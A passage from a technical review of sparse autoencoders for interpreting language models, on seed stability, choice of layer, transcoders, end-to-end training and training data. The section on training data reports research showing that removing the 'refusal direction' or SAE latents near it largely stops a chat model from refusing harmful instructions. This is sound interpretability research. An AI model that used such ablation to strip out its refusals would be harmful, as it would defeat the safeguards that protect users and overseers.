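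The method has limits for comparing settings. Its result depends on the text, and the same dictionaries differed about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals. Suvorikova and colleagues also warn that a large transfer doesn't prove that two latents mean the same thing or affect the output equally. The method should work for dictionaries of unequal width, but their experiments compared only dictionaries of equal width.

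A claim about what a latent does needs a separate test of the latent's effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test on the network's output, alongside how many have a high decoder cosine. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose used their matching rule to measure how much two dictionaries differ by chance alone. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

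Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia in all, and on average about 35% of the latents in one run were still absent from the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero, which suggests that more runs would not turn up all the missing latents.

Overlap between seeds fell as the dictionary got wider and as *k* increased, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which helps explain why earlier studies found that small ReLU dictionaries trained with different seeds shared over 90% of their latents.

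To measure the repeatability of individual latents, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of those runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The average latent recurred in about 75%. That is well above the 42% for Pythia, but they didn't require the encoders to match, and they used a narrower dictionary on a different network.

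The table gives some of their results for other SAEs of the same width on the same layer. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
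| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU dictionary is by far the most repeatable, but it reconstructs the vectors least well. Repeatability alone is no reason to choose it, since a poor method can also give repeatable results. Dictionaries that reconstruct equally well can differ in stability. The JumpReLU dictionary with an L0 of 93 reconstructs as well as TopK with *k* = 80 and has about a third as many unstable latents, though it uses more latents per token. Training for longer helps only up to a point, since about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

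A high *k* can reduce the match between seeds much more than this table suggests. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Pythia-70m from three seeds at each of three sparsity levels, using 8,192 latents and a billion tokens. About 64% of the latents had a match in both of the other runs at *k* = 64, about 56% at *k* = 128, and only 3.4% at *k* = 256.

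Most of the latents at *k* = 256 were dead (never active). But even among the live latents, only about 16% were stable, and adjusting the cosine threshold for each *k* did not eliminate the gap. A plausible reason is that activation vectors in this model have only 512 dimensions, so many different dictionaries could reconstruct them well by combining 256 directions for each vector. The sparsity limit would then do little to favour one dictionary over another.

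Few people can do 96 runs, or even three, for every setting, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which latents would reappear in others. The best single predictor was "neighbor crowding", the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranked the stable one higher about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often a latent is active. Combining six such statistics raised the figure to 87%.

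Latents in crowded regions were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 small it did worse than guessing until they rescaled the statistics to suit that model, after which it reached 77%. The predictor is therefore useful for screening a downloaded dictionary, but it doesn't replace a second run.

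Even these experiments probably underestimate the noise. In all three studies, every run used the same data order, and Lim and colleagues note that this likely makes the dictionaries easier to match. Two people working independently would usually shuffle their data differently as well. Comparing dictionaries within a published suite can also hide the noise. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so two of its dictionaries may look more alike than two independent ones would.

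Testing whether a setting matters requires runs with at least two seeds at each value. Suppose two runs at *k* = 32 share 70% of their latents and two runs at *k* = 64 share 64%. If a run at 32 and a run at 64 share 62%, the change in *k* explains almost none of the difference between them. If they share only 40%, it explains much of the difference. Two seeds are needed at both values because the experiments above show that the variation between seeds changes with the setting.

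### Interpretable latents that do not come back

Many orphans look meaningful. In one of the Pythia runs, Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting which texts would activate the latent. The latent's partner in the other run had a cosine of just 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. If a latent like this shows something real that the other run missed, each seed might count as a viewpoint.

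*PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve equations from physics, describes the dictionaries from different seeds as "different but equally valid" decompositions, even when the average cosine between matched latents is only about 0.35. It also reports that its results on where in the network the important computation happens were stable across seeds, although the individual latents were not. Those results may well be sound, because they don't depend on any particular latent. But equal reconstruction is poor evidence that the dictionaries are equally valid, because SAEs can reconstruct well even when their directions are barely more alike than random ones.

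A readable description also doesn't show that a latent reflects something the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. The share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still get high scores. Evidently, a random network preserves some patterns in the input text well enough for an SAE to pick them up.

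In the trained GPT-2, the unstable latents also contributed less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the stable latents still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token prediction far more.

The descriptions of unstable and stable latents also differed. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

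Claims about the Supreme Court latent that pass the accuracy test hold whichever seed produced it. But the seed doesn't explain why one run found the latent and the other did not. We can predict what kind of difference a change in width or *k* will make, because a wider dictionary has room for narrower latents and a lower *k* lets the SAE use fewer at a time. Changing the seed is more like drawing a new random sample for an opinion poll than changing viewpoint, because nobody can predict what kind of latent a particular seed, such as 42, will tend to produce.

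Disagreement between seeds is an even bigger problem for a realist, who believes there is a true dictionary to recover. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if separate runs do not learn roughly the same dictionary, they cannot all be recovering the true one.

It helps to combine the dictionaries from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents, removed near duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's vectors about as well as an ordinary SAE. It did slightly better on automatic interpretation and on detecting concepts, and slightly worse on two tests of editing concepts. The drawback is that this method requires training several SAEs to get one.

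### Latents or subspaces

A latent that never comes back may still be part of something that does. Suppose three latents in one run point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and three latents in another run point along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2).$$

These directions are also at right angles to one another, and either set can describe every point in the space. But the highest cosine between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 2/3, just under the threshold. Under the matching rule, none of these latents would count as shared between the two runs, although both sets cover the same subspace.

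The sparsity limit determines which set is right only under certain conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains one of these conditions using the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent.

If two different combinations of at most *k* latents gave the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2*k* latents that sums to zero. So if the spark is greater than 2*k*, each vector has at most one description in that dictionary that uses *k* or fewer latents. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* notes that, even then, recovering the true dictionary from data requires strong further assumptions. Barez and colleagues add that directions in large language models probably overlap too much for the classical guarantees to apply.

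Three or more features that lie in one plane violate the spark condition whenever *k* is 2 or more. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, and the condition requires it to be greater than 2*k*. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane, and each activation vector was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found the region that contains them.

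The same seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable latents spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective rank of 59–65% of the full space compared with 80–81%. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run also approximated the unstable latents in other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that runs with different seeds often learn different axes for a shared region, though they don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

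For stable latents, there seems to be no need to compare subspaces instead of individual latents. Lim and colleagues checked whether a latent in a crowded region might pass the 0.7 threshold merely because another latent happened to point in a similar direction. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next-best match. The matches were therefore the same latent, not just another direction in the same region. But this check covers only latents that have a match, so it doesn't show what is happening with the rest.

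For unstable latents, the subspace is the better unit to compare, but it supports much weaker claims. In a space of 768 dimensions, 59–65% is roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, far too many for a person to read as one concept. Shared subspaces are also easy to find if their size isn't limited, because a dictionary with 16,384 latents normally spans the whole activation space, so any direction is some combination of its latents. It would be much stronger evidence if two or three latents in one run spanned the same small subspace as two or three in another. That would justify saying that both dictionaries describe that subspace, but not that the network divides it along the directions of either run's latents.

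## Choosing the layer and component

Unlike dictionaries that differ only in their seed, dictionaries trained on different layers, or on different components of one layer, describe different activation vectors. It is therefore unclear whether they can be views of the same thing.

### Three places in one layer

In the notation of *MoRFI* (2026), slightly adapted, layer ℓ of a transformer updates the residual stream in two steps:

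$$b^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell-1}))$$

$$h^{\ell} = b^{\ell} + \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(b^{\ell}))$$

Here *h*<sup>ℓ−1</sup> is the stream as it enters the layer, *h*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the stream as it leaves, and LayerNorm rescales a vector before a block uses it. Researchers call *h*<sup>ℓ</sup> and the two blocks' outputs hook points, places where an SAE can attach.

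A toy stream with three numbers, standing for "French", "plural" and "question", shows what each hook point leaves out.

| | French | Plural | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream entering the layer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention output | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| MLP output | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Stream leaving the layer | 0 | 3 | 2 |

A dictionary trained on the stream shows what is available at a given depth. A perfect one for the stream leaving the layer would have "plural" and "question" active, but it would not show that "plural" has just arrived from another token or that the MLP has erased "French". A dictionary trained on a block's output shows what that block has changed, so one for the MLP output would show the erasure, as a latent pointing away from "French", but would omit "plural", which the next layer is about to receive.

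The choice also affects experiments that edit the network. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares the MLP output and the residual stream at layer 31 of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot. When an SAE's reconstruction replaced the MLP output, the robot succeeded at 83% of its tasks, compared with 67% for the stream. With latents set to zero, success was 75% for the MLP output and 52% for the stream. Edits to the MLP output probably do less harm because it is only one term in the sum that forms the stream, so the other terms stay intact. The stream results varied by about 25 percentage points either way, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The paper's main experiments use the stream because they require edits that change behaviour.

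The layers that matter can differ between hook points. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores how much each number in a network contributes to making verbs agree with their subjects. The high scores were concentrated in the last two layers for MLP outputs, leaned only somewhat towards later layers for the residual stream, and were scattered for attention outputs. These scores are for individual numbers rather than SAE latents, but they are a reason not to compare an MLP dictionary from one layer with a stream dictionary from another.

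### A new view or a new subject

Moving an SAE to another layer arguably changes its subject, not its viewpoint. If the target is the set of activation vectors at one place in the network, layers 5 and 20 are different targets, so the same-target test fails. On this narrow reading, their dictionaries cannot disagree. If layer 20 has a latent for sarcasm and layer 5 has none, both dictionaries may be complete. Every claim then has to name the place it describes. "The network represents sarcasm after layer 20" is a proper claim, but a search of layer 5 cannot show that the network has no feature for sarcasm.

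The target could instead be the network's whole computation on a given text. The layers are then stages of one process, and dictionaries from different layers can pass the same-target test. This broader definition is closer to how people talk about "the model's features", but it requires more evidence. A latent at layer 20 gives us information about the computation only if later layers use it, so the accuracy test has to include interventions. We also have to explain differences between the dictionaries. If there is a latent for French at layer 5 and nothing similar at layer 20, we need to know whether the network erased the information, moved it to other tokens or stored it along another direction.

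We can translate the activation vectors themselves from an earlier layer to a later one by running the network. Given the residual stream at layer 5 for a token and all the tokens before it, we can run the layers in between and get that token's vector at layer 20 exactly. We generally can't go back, because the network may have discarded information on the way.

No single layer can dominate the others if the purposes of a comparison include finding out when the network has computed something. The text of an exam question determines everything the network computes from it, but it doesn't show at which layer the network has worked out the answer. In the telescope example, a one-way relation like this was enough for the sharp picture to dominate the blurred one. If it were enough here, layer 5 would dominate layer 20, and the input text would dominate both.

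### How long latents last

The residual stream carries a feature forward unless some block changes it, so many latents should reappear in the next layer. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, tested this on the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, using a separate Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for each layer. They paired the latents of two layers one to one, choosing the pairing with the smallest squared difference between the two dictionaries' weights.

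Stream vectors get longer with depth, and the JumpReLU thresholds grow with them. To account for this, Balagansky and colleagues multiply each decoder direction by its latent's threshold and divide the encoder row and bias by the same number. The SAE's output stays the same, but the decoder weights reflect the scale of the layer. They then had GPT-4o mini compare the published descriptions of paired latents and label each pair as the same, possibly the same or different.

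Almost no pairs counted as the same in the first layers, and the share that did began to rise after layer 10. When the comparison started from layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

The poor early matches may be due more to sparsity than to depth. The dictionaries for layers 0 to 4 had L0 values between 59 and 141, while those for layers 5 to 24 stayed between 68 and 83. When Balagansky and colleagues switched to dictionaries with more even L0 values, the matched latents approximated the next layer's vectors better.

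They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the stream with one layer's SAE, reordered the latents and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this did little harm to the model's predictions. In the later layers, however, it worked no better than passing on the earlier SAE's reconstruction without matching, so the success partly reflects how little one layer changes the stream.

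Paulo and Belrose warn that these positive results probably depend on all the Gemma Scope SAEs sharing a single seed. The shared initialization doesn't seem to have given most same-numbered latents the same meaning across layers, since pairing latents by number alone gave a poor match. But it could still have led the SAEs to choose the same directions where several choices were possible. Measuring how much this matters would require a second seed, which Gemma Scope doesn't have.

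Interventions are less exposed to this problem because they test whether the network passes a direction on, which a shared seed can't cause, even if it makes two directions look alike. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) traced each active latent in the stream back to its closest match in the previous layer's stream, the MLP output and the attention output. They then removed the matching direction from the relevant vector and checked whether the later latent became inactive. This happened much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed one chosen at random from the five closest.

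The tracing by Laptev and colleagues gives a rough history of the latents in Gemma 2 2B. Up to about layer 5, many latents had no active match anywhere. After layer 18, fewer came from the MLP alone and more came directly from the previous layer's stream, which suggests that late layers create fewer new features. Few latents traced back to attention. Laptev and colleagues had to train their own SAEs for the attention comparison, because Gemma Scope's attention SAEs use vectors of 2,048 numbers from inside the attention block, while its other SAEs use vectors of 2,304. They first suspected that their own SAEs were the cause of the low attention count, but they saw a similar pattern in Llama Scope.

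There is less evidence about MLP outputs. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) say that SAEs trained on nearby MLP outputs learn disjoint sets of features, citing Balagansky and colleagues. The claim is plausible, since an MLP output contains no copy of the previous one, but the cited study doesn't support it because it covered only the residual stream.

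### Dictionaries that span several layers

Training a single dictionary on several layers avoids the need to match latents across layers afterwards. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) treats the stream vector at each layer as a separate training example, so the same latent can be active at many layers. A crosscoder combines the layers more closely by computing one set of activations from the vectors at several layers together. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for every layer it helps to reconstruct.

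Both methods adopt the wide reading, since they use one dictionary to describe many layers. They are convenient for following a feature through the network, but they give poor evidence that the feature persists across layers. In a crosscoder, using one latent to describe something at five layers incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using five separate latents, so training favours latents that span layers.

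*ReSAE* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains a dictionary only on what is new. It first fits a linear prediction of one layer's vector from an earlier layer's vector, and then subtracts the prediction:

$$r^{(m+1)} = h^{(m+1)} - (A_m h^{(m)} + c_m)$$

In the toy stream above, if the best prediction were a plain copy, the remainder would be (−2, 3, 1), which combines the changes made by both blocks. A feature that the network carries forward unchanged would disappear, so the lack of a latent for it in such a dictionary would not mean that the layer lacks the feature.

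### Rebuilding a vector or imitating a block

An ordinary SAE reconstructs the vector it receives, while a transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. In the toy example, an SAE on the MLP output could have a latent for erasing "French" without showing what made the MLP erase it. A transcoder's encoder directions lie in the MLP's input space, so each latent connects a condition on the input to an effect on the output.

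Paulo and colleagues trained both kinds on the MLPs of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents and 8 billion tokens. They also trained skip transcoders, which add a linear map from the input straight to the output:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

In the table, detection measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to identify which texts activate the latent. Fuzzing measures whether the model can identify if the right words are highlighted. The last two rows give the increase in Pythia's prediction loss when the dictionary's output replaces the real MLP output.

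| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, *k* = 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Fuzzing, *k* = 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Loss increase, *k* = 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Loss increase, *k* = 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |

The plain transcoder has more readable latents than the SAE but preserves less of the model's behaviour. Its loss also gets worse when *k* doubles, although extra latents should help, so there may have been a problem in training. The skip transcoder beats the SAE in every row. It also beat the SAE on Gemma 2 2B, where it increased the loss by 0.53, compared with 1.60 for the SAE.

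But part of the skip transcoder's output comes from a linear map, which the SAE lacks. This map is not sparse, and no latent describes what goes through it. Comparing the two at the same *k* therefore understates how much a person has to read to understand the skip transcoder's output.

These scores can't show whether either method finds the units that an MLP uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this in *Sparse Transformer* by building a five-layer language model for children's stories in which at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active on any token. Each active neuron adds a known direction to the output, so the output is a sparse sum, as an SAE assumes. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of these MLPs, each with 8,192 latents and *k* = 8.

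The transcoder's error was 1% of the variation in the MLP output, against 3.8% for the SAE. The average cosine between a true direction and the closest learned one was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE's decoder. Random directions would score about 0.24 in this 256-dimensional space, so the SAE did better than chance, but its decoder directions were still far from the true dictionary even though that dictionary was available to it.

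An exact match in form between the transcoder and this unusual MLP is unlikely to explain the transcoder's advantage. Korznikov and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison with other values of *k* and with BatchTopK, using three seeds each. The transcoder still scored higher, for example 0.661 to 0.378 at *k* = 4. Its advantage could still be smaller for an ordinary MLP, in which many neurons are active at once.

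Transcoders can also span layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the cross-layer transcoder, which takes the input of one MLP and predicts its contributions to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. This helps with tracing a computation but makes it harder to say which layer a latent describes.

### Preserving the network's final output

A dictionary can also be trained to preserve the whole network's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert the SAE's reconstruction into the network, run the remaining layers and compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The reconstruction need not resemble the original vector.

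This leaves a loophole, because the altered vector could lead to the right output through a different computation. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which also penalises errors at the later layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \varphi\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{n-\ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{n-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here *y* and *ŷ* are the original and altered outputs, *a*<sup>(k)</sup> and *â*<sup>(k)</sup> are the original and altered vectors at layer *k*, and *n* is the number of layers. The numbers φ and β set the weights of the penalties.

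Three SAEs were compared at layer 6 of GPT-2 small's residual stream. Each started with 46,080 latents, and their settings were chosen to give similar increases in prediction loss.

| What the SAE must preserve | L0 | Latents in use | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The final output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The final output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

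The ordinary SAE needs about two and a half times as many active latents as the purely end-to-end one for the same performance, so many of its latents must describe patterns that matter little for GPT-2's predictions. But with the purely end-to-end SAE, the vectors at later layers were much further from the originals, which shows that the loophole did affect the result. Its latents were also quite different when it was trained with a different seed, unlike those of the other two SAEs. Adding the later layers to the loss solved both problems, though end-to-end training of either kind took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

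Later methods are meant to give these benefits with less compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains an ordinary SAE first, then briefly fine-tunes it on reconstruction error and KL divergence. It rescales the KL term at every step so that the two terms count equally, and reports slightly larger gains than full end-to-end training.

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train each layer's latents to predict the next layer's. They start from the last layer, which has to match the network's output, and work backwards. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as for an SAE. Across eight language models, latents in adjacent layers corresponded more closely than with the other methods they tried. But they note that this measure overlaps with what they trained for, so they rely more on interventions.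 As with crosscoders, the close correspondence doesn't show that the network's own features persist.

### The five tests applied

The table takes an ordinary SAE as the starting point and applies the tests to each change.

| Change | Same target | Repeatable | Accurate | Translatable | Undominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another layer or component | Only on the wide reading | Needs independent seeds at both places | Needs interventions | Vectors exactly, but only forwards; latents partly | Yes, if purposes include when or where something happens |
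| Transcoder on the same MLP | Yes, both rebuild its output | Ranking held over three seeds | Closer to the known units in a small model | Relation between individual latents unclear | Yes |
| End-to-end, final output only | Yes | No | Right output by a different route | Poorly | Only if a low L0 matters most |
| End-to-end with later layers | Yes | Yes | Yes, for output and later vectors | Partly | Yes |

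On the narrow reading, choosing a layer only determines which part of the network the dictionary describes, so it is neither a viewpoint nor an error. On the wide reading it can be a viewpoint, but the noise level has to be measured at the layers concerned, since Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from different seeds agreed less in the earliest layers and the last one than in the middle. In the small models GPT-2 and SmolLM, the dictionaries agreed more on MLP outputs than on the residual stream, but in Pythia they did not.

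For explaining what an MLP block does, a skip transcoder is as good as or better than an SAE on the block's output in almost every respect. The remaining doubt is about the transcoder's linear map, which bypasses the latents, so someone who wants every part of the output to come from a readable latent still has a reason to use the SAE. This comparison does not extend to the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues could not apply tests of unlearning and concept erasure to their transcoders, because those tests need latents that hold all the information in the stream at a given position.

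The ordinary SAE and the end-to-end SAE that also preserves later layers give the clearest pair of viewpoints. Both describe the same vectors, and each learns similar latents when the seed changes. Braun and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 that the ordinary SAE represented faithfully and the end-to-end one did not. Changing that direction had little effect on the output, as one would expect from the difference between the two losses. The ordinary SAE is better for finding out what a vector contains, and the end-to-end SAE is better for finding out which parts of it the network uses, though it takes longer to train. The two dictionaries can't be fully matched, because some of the end-to-end latents pointed in directions very different from any in the ordinary dictionary.

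## Choosing the training data

After choosing a layer, researchers have to choose the text they will run through the network to collect activation vectors for training the SAE. A feature that is common in web pages can be very rare in chat transcripts, or vice versa, and its frequency affects whether the SAE learns a latent for it.

### When a rare feature gets a latent

The training loss is an average over tokens, so an error on a rare kind of token adds little to it. Suppose a feature is present on a fraction *p* of the tokens, where it adds a vector of length *a* to the activation vector, in a direction that no other latent covers. Without a latent of its own, the feature causes a squared error of *a*² on each of those tokens. With one, and with an L1 penalty of weight λ, the loss is lowest when the latent's activation is *a* − λ/2. The remaining error and the penalty then add up to λ*a*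 − λ²/4, so the latent lowers the average loss by

$$p\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 .$$

Let *a* be 2.5 and λ be 1, so that the latent lowers the loss by 4 on each token where the feature is present. The feature is a request for something harmful, present on 1 in 10,000 tokens of web text and 1 in 100 tokens of chat. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one more latent, which could either represent this feature or split an existing latent for numbers into one for years and one for prices. Numbers make up 5% of tokens in both kinds of text, and the split lowers the loss by 0.05 on each number token.

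| Use of the last latent | Average saving on web text | Average saving on chat |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Splitting numbers | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

On web text, the split lowers the training loss about six times as much as a latent for harmful requests would, so the dictionary learns the split instead. When the same network is run on chat, the latent for harmful requests lowers the loss 16 times as much as the split. The two lower it equally when the harmful-request feature is present on 1 in 1,600 tokens. A mixture of web text and chat would reach that frequency with a little over 5% of its tokens from chat.

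Adding more web text would not help. A sample of 400 million tokens would contain 40,000 examples of the feature, probably plenty to learn a direction from, but splitting numbers into finer features would still reduce the loss more per token.

Strength matters as well as frequency, because the saving grows roughly with the square of *a*. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that BatchTopK favors strong activations even more, since rare but very strong ones can take places in a batch that weaker, more frequent ones would have used. On Pythia 160M, letting only some latents compete in each batch improved concept detection but made reconstruction modestly worse. On artificial data, their method reconstructed much worse than BatchTopK, so they could not yet check whether it recovers known features better.

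One can also change the average itself. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Specialized SAEs, a method by Muhamed and colleagues that uses a search engine to collect text about a narrow subject and then trains with a "tilted" loss. If ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the loss on token *i* in a batch of *N*, the tilted loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\ell_i}\right),$$

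where a larger *t* gives more weight to the worst tokens. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. Bringing that one down to 1 lowers the ordinary average by 0.04, but it lowers the tilted loss with *t* = 1 by about 0.43. Tilting therefore has much the same effect as making the badly reconstructed tokens more common in the data.

### Refusals in web text and in chat

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using a feature that matters for safety, the "refusal direction" that Arditi and colleagues had found in chat models. This direction is the average activation vector at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Removing it from the network largely stops the model from refusing.

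Kissane and colleagues trained two ReLU SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They used the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, for one and LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots, for the other. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens, with all other settings the same. The Pile text also had the same chat formatting, so formatting alone can't explain the differences between the SAEs.

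| Trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

Each SAE is sparser and more accurate on its own kind of text. A dictionary's L0 therefore also depends on the text, which matters when choosing the sparsity level. The difference in explained variance is only about six percentage points, but that alone is not enough to conclude that either dictionary would do for studying refusals.

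The gap was far larger on the refusal direction itself. A single latent from the chat SAE approximated the direction better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE. The most important chat latents were active at the end of harmful requests or, with the opposite sign, at the end of harmless ones. One of the most important Pile latents responded mainly to line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

The Pile SAE had a latent related to harm, but it was active on or around words like "bomb" and "terrorists", not specifically at the end of a harmful request. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so an SAE trained on it gains little from having a latent for those instructions. They also took the latent in each SAE closest to the refusal direction, removed its direction from the network, and gave the model 100 harmful instructions.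 Removing the chat SAE's latent reduced refusals more than removing the Pile SAE's latent, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

They also trained SAEs on the base version of Qwen, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with text from the Pile. For this task, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model version.

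The experiment used one small model, one SAE design and one run per dataset. A second seed could change which latents appear, so the 32-to-1 ratio doesn't precisely measure the effect of the data. But the effect is in the direction we would expect from the loss, and an SAE trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also beat the Pile SAE.

### Narrower text, and text from the network itself

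Training on medical text gave a similar result. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 models, using 195,000 clinical questions and answers. These SAEs explained up to 20% more variance than SAEs trained on broad data, and a larger share of their remaining error was nonlinear, so a better list of directions would not have captured it. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to rethink training ever larger general-purpose SAEs.

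That conclusion depends on what the SAE is for. A medical SAE would probably do worse on legal contracts, just as the chat SAE did worse on the Pile. Kissane and colleagues had hoped to train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, but they now think this is much less likely to work. They suggest either training an extremely wide SAE on diverse data or fine-tuning an existing one on the domain of interest.

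Researchers could also try to avoid choosing a dataset by training on text the network generates. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) prompted each model with only the start-of-text token and collected about 100 million tokens of output for most models. They expected SAEs trained on this output to find fewer artefacts, because unfamiliar text might push the network into states it was never trained to handle.

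Training SAEs on text sampled from the model itself gives mixed results. On Pythia 2.8B, two SAEs trained on this text with different seeds shared 29% of their latents, compared with 13–22% for three instruction datasets. On Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text had almost no advantage, since it and two of the three instruction datasets all gave about 71%. Compared with ordinary web data, the model's own text gave the lowest overlap between seeds in four of five models, but it did better in 12 of 18 classification comparisons.

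Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", latents active on more than 10% of random token sequences. SAEs trained on text generated by the model itself had fewer of them in five of seven models. But the name can be misleading, because a latent that tracks a token's position in the text would correctly be active on random tokens too.

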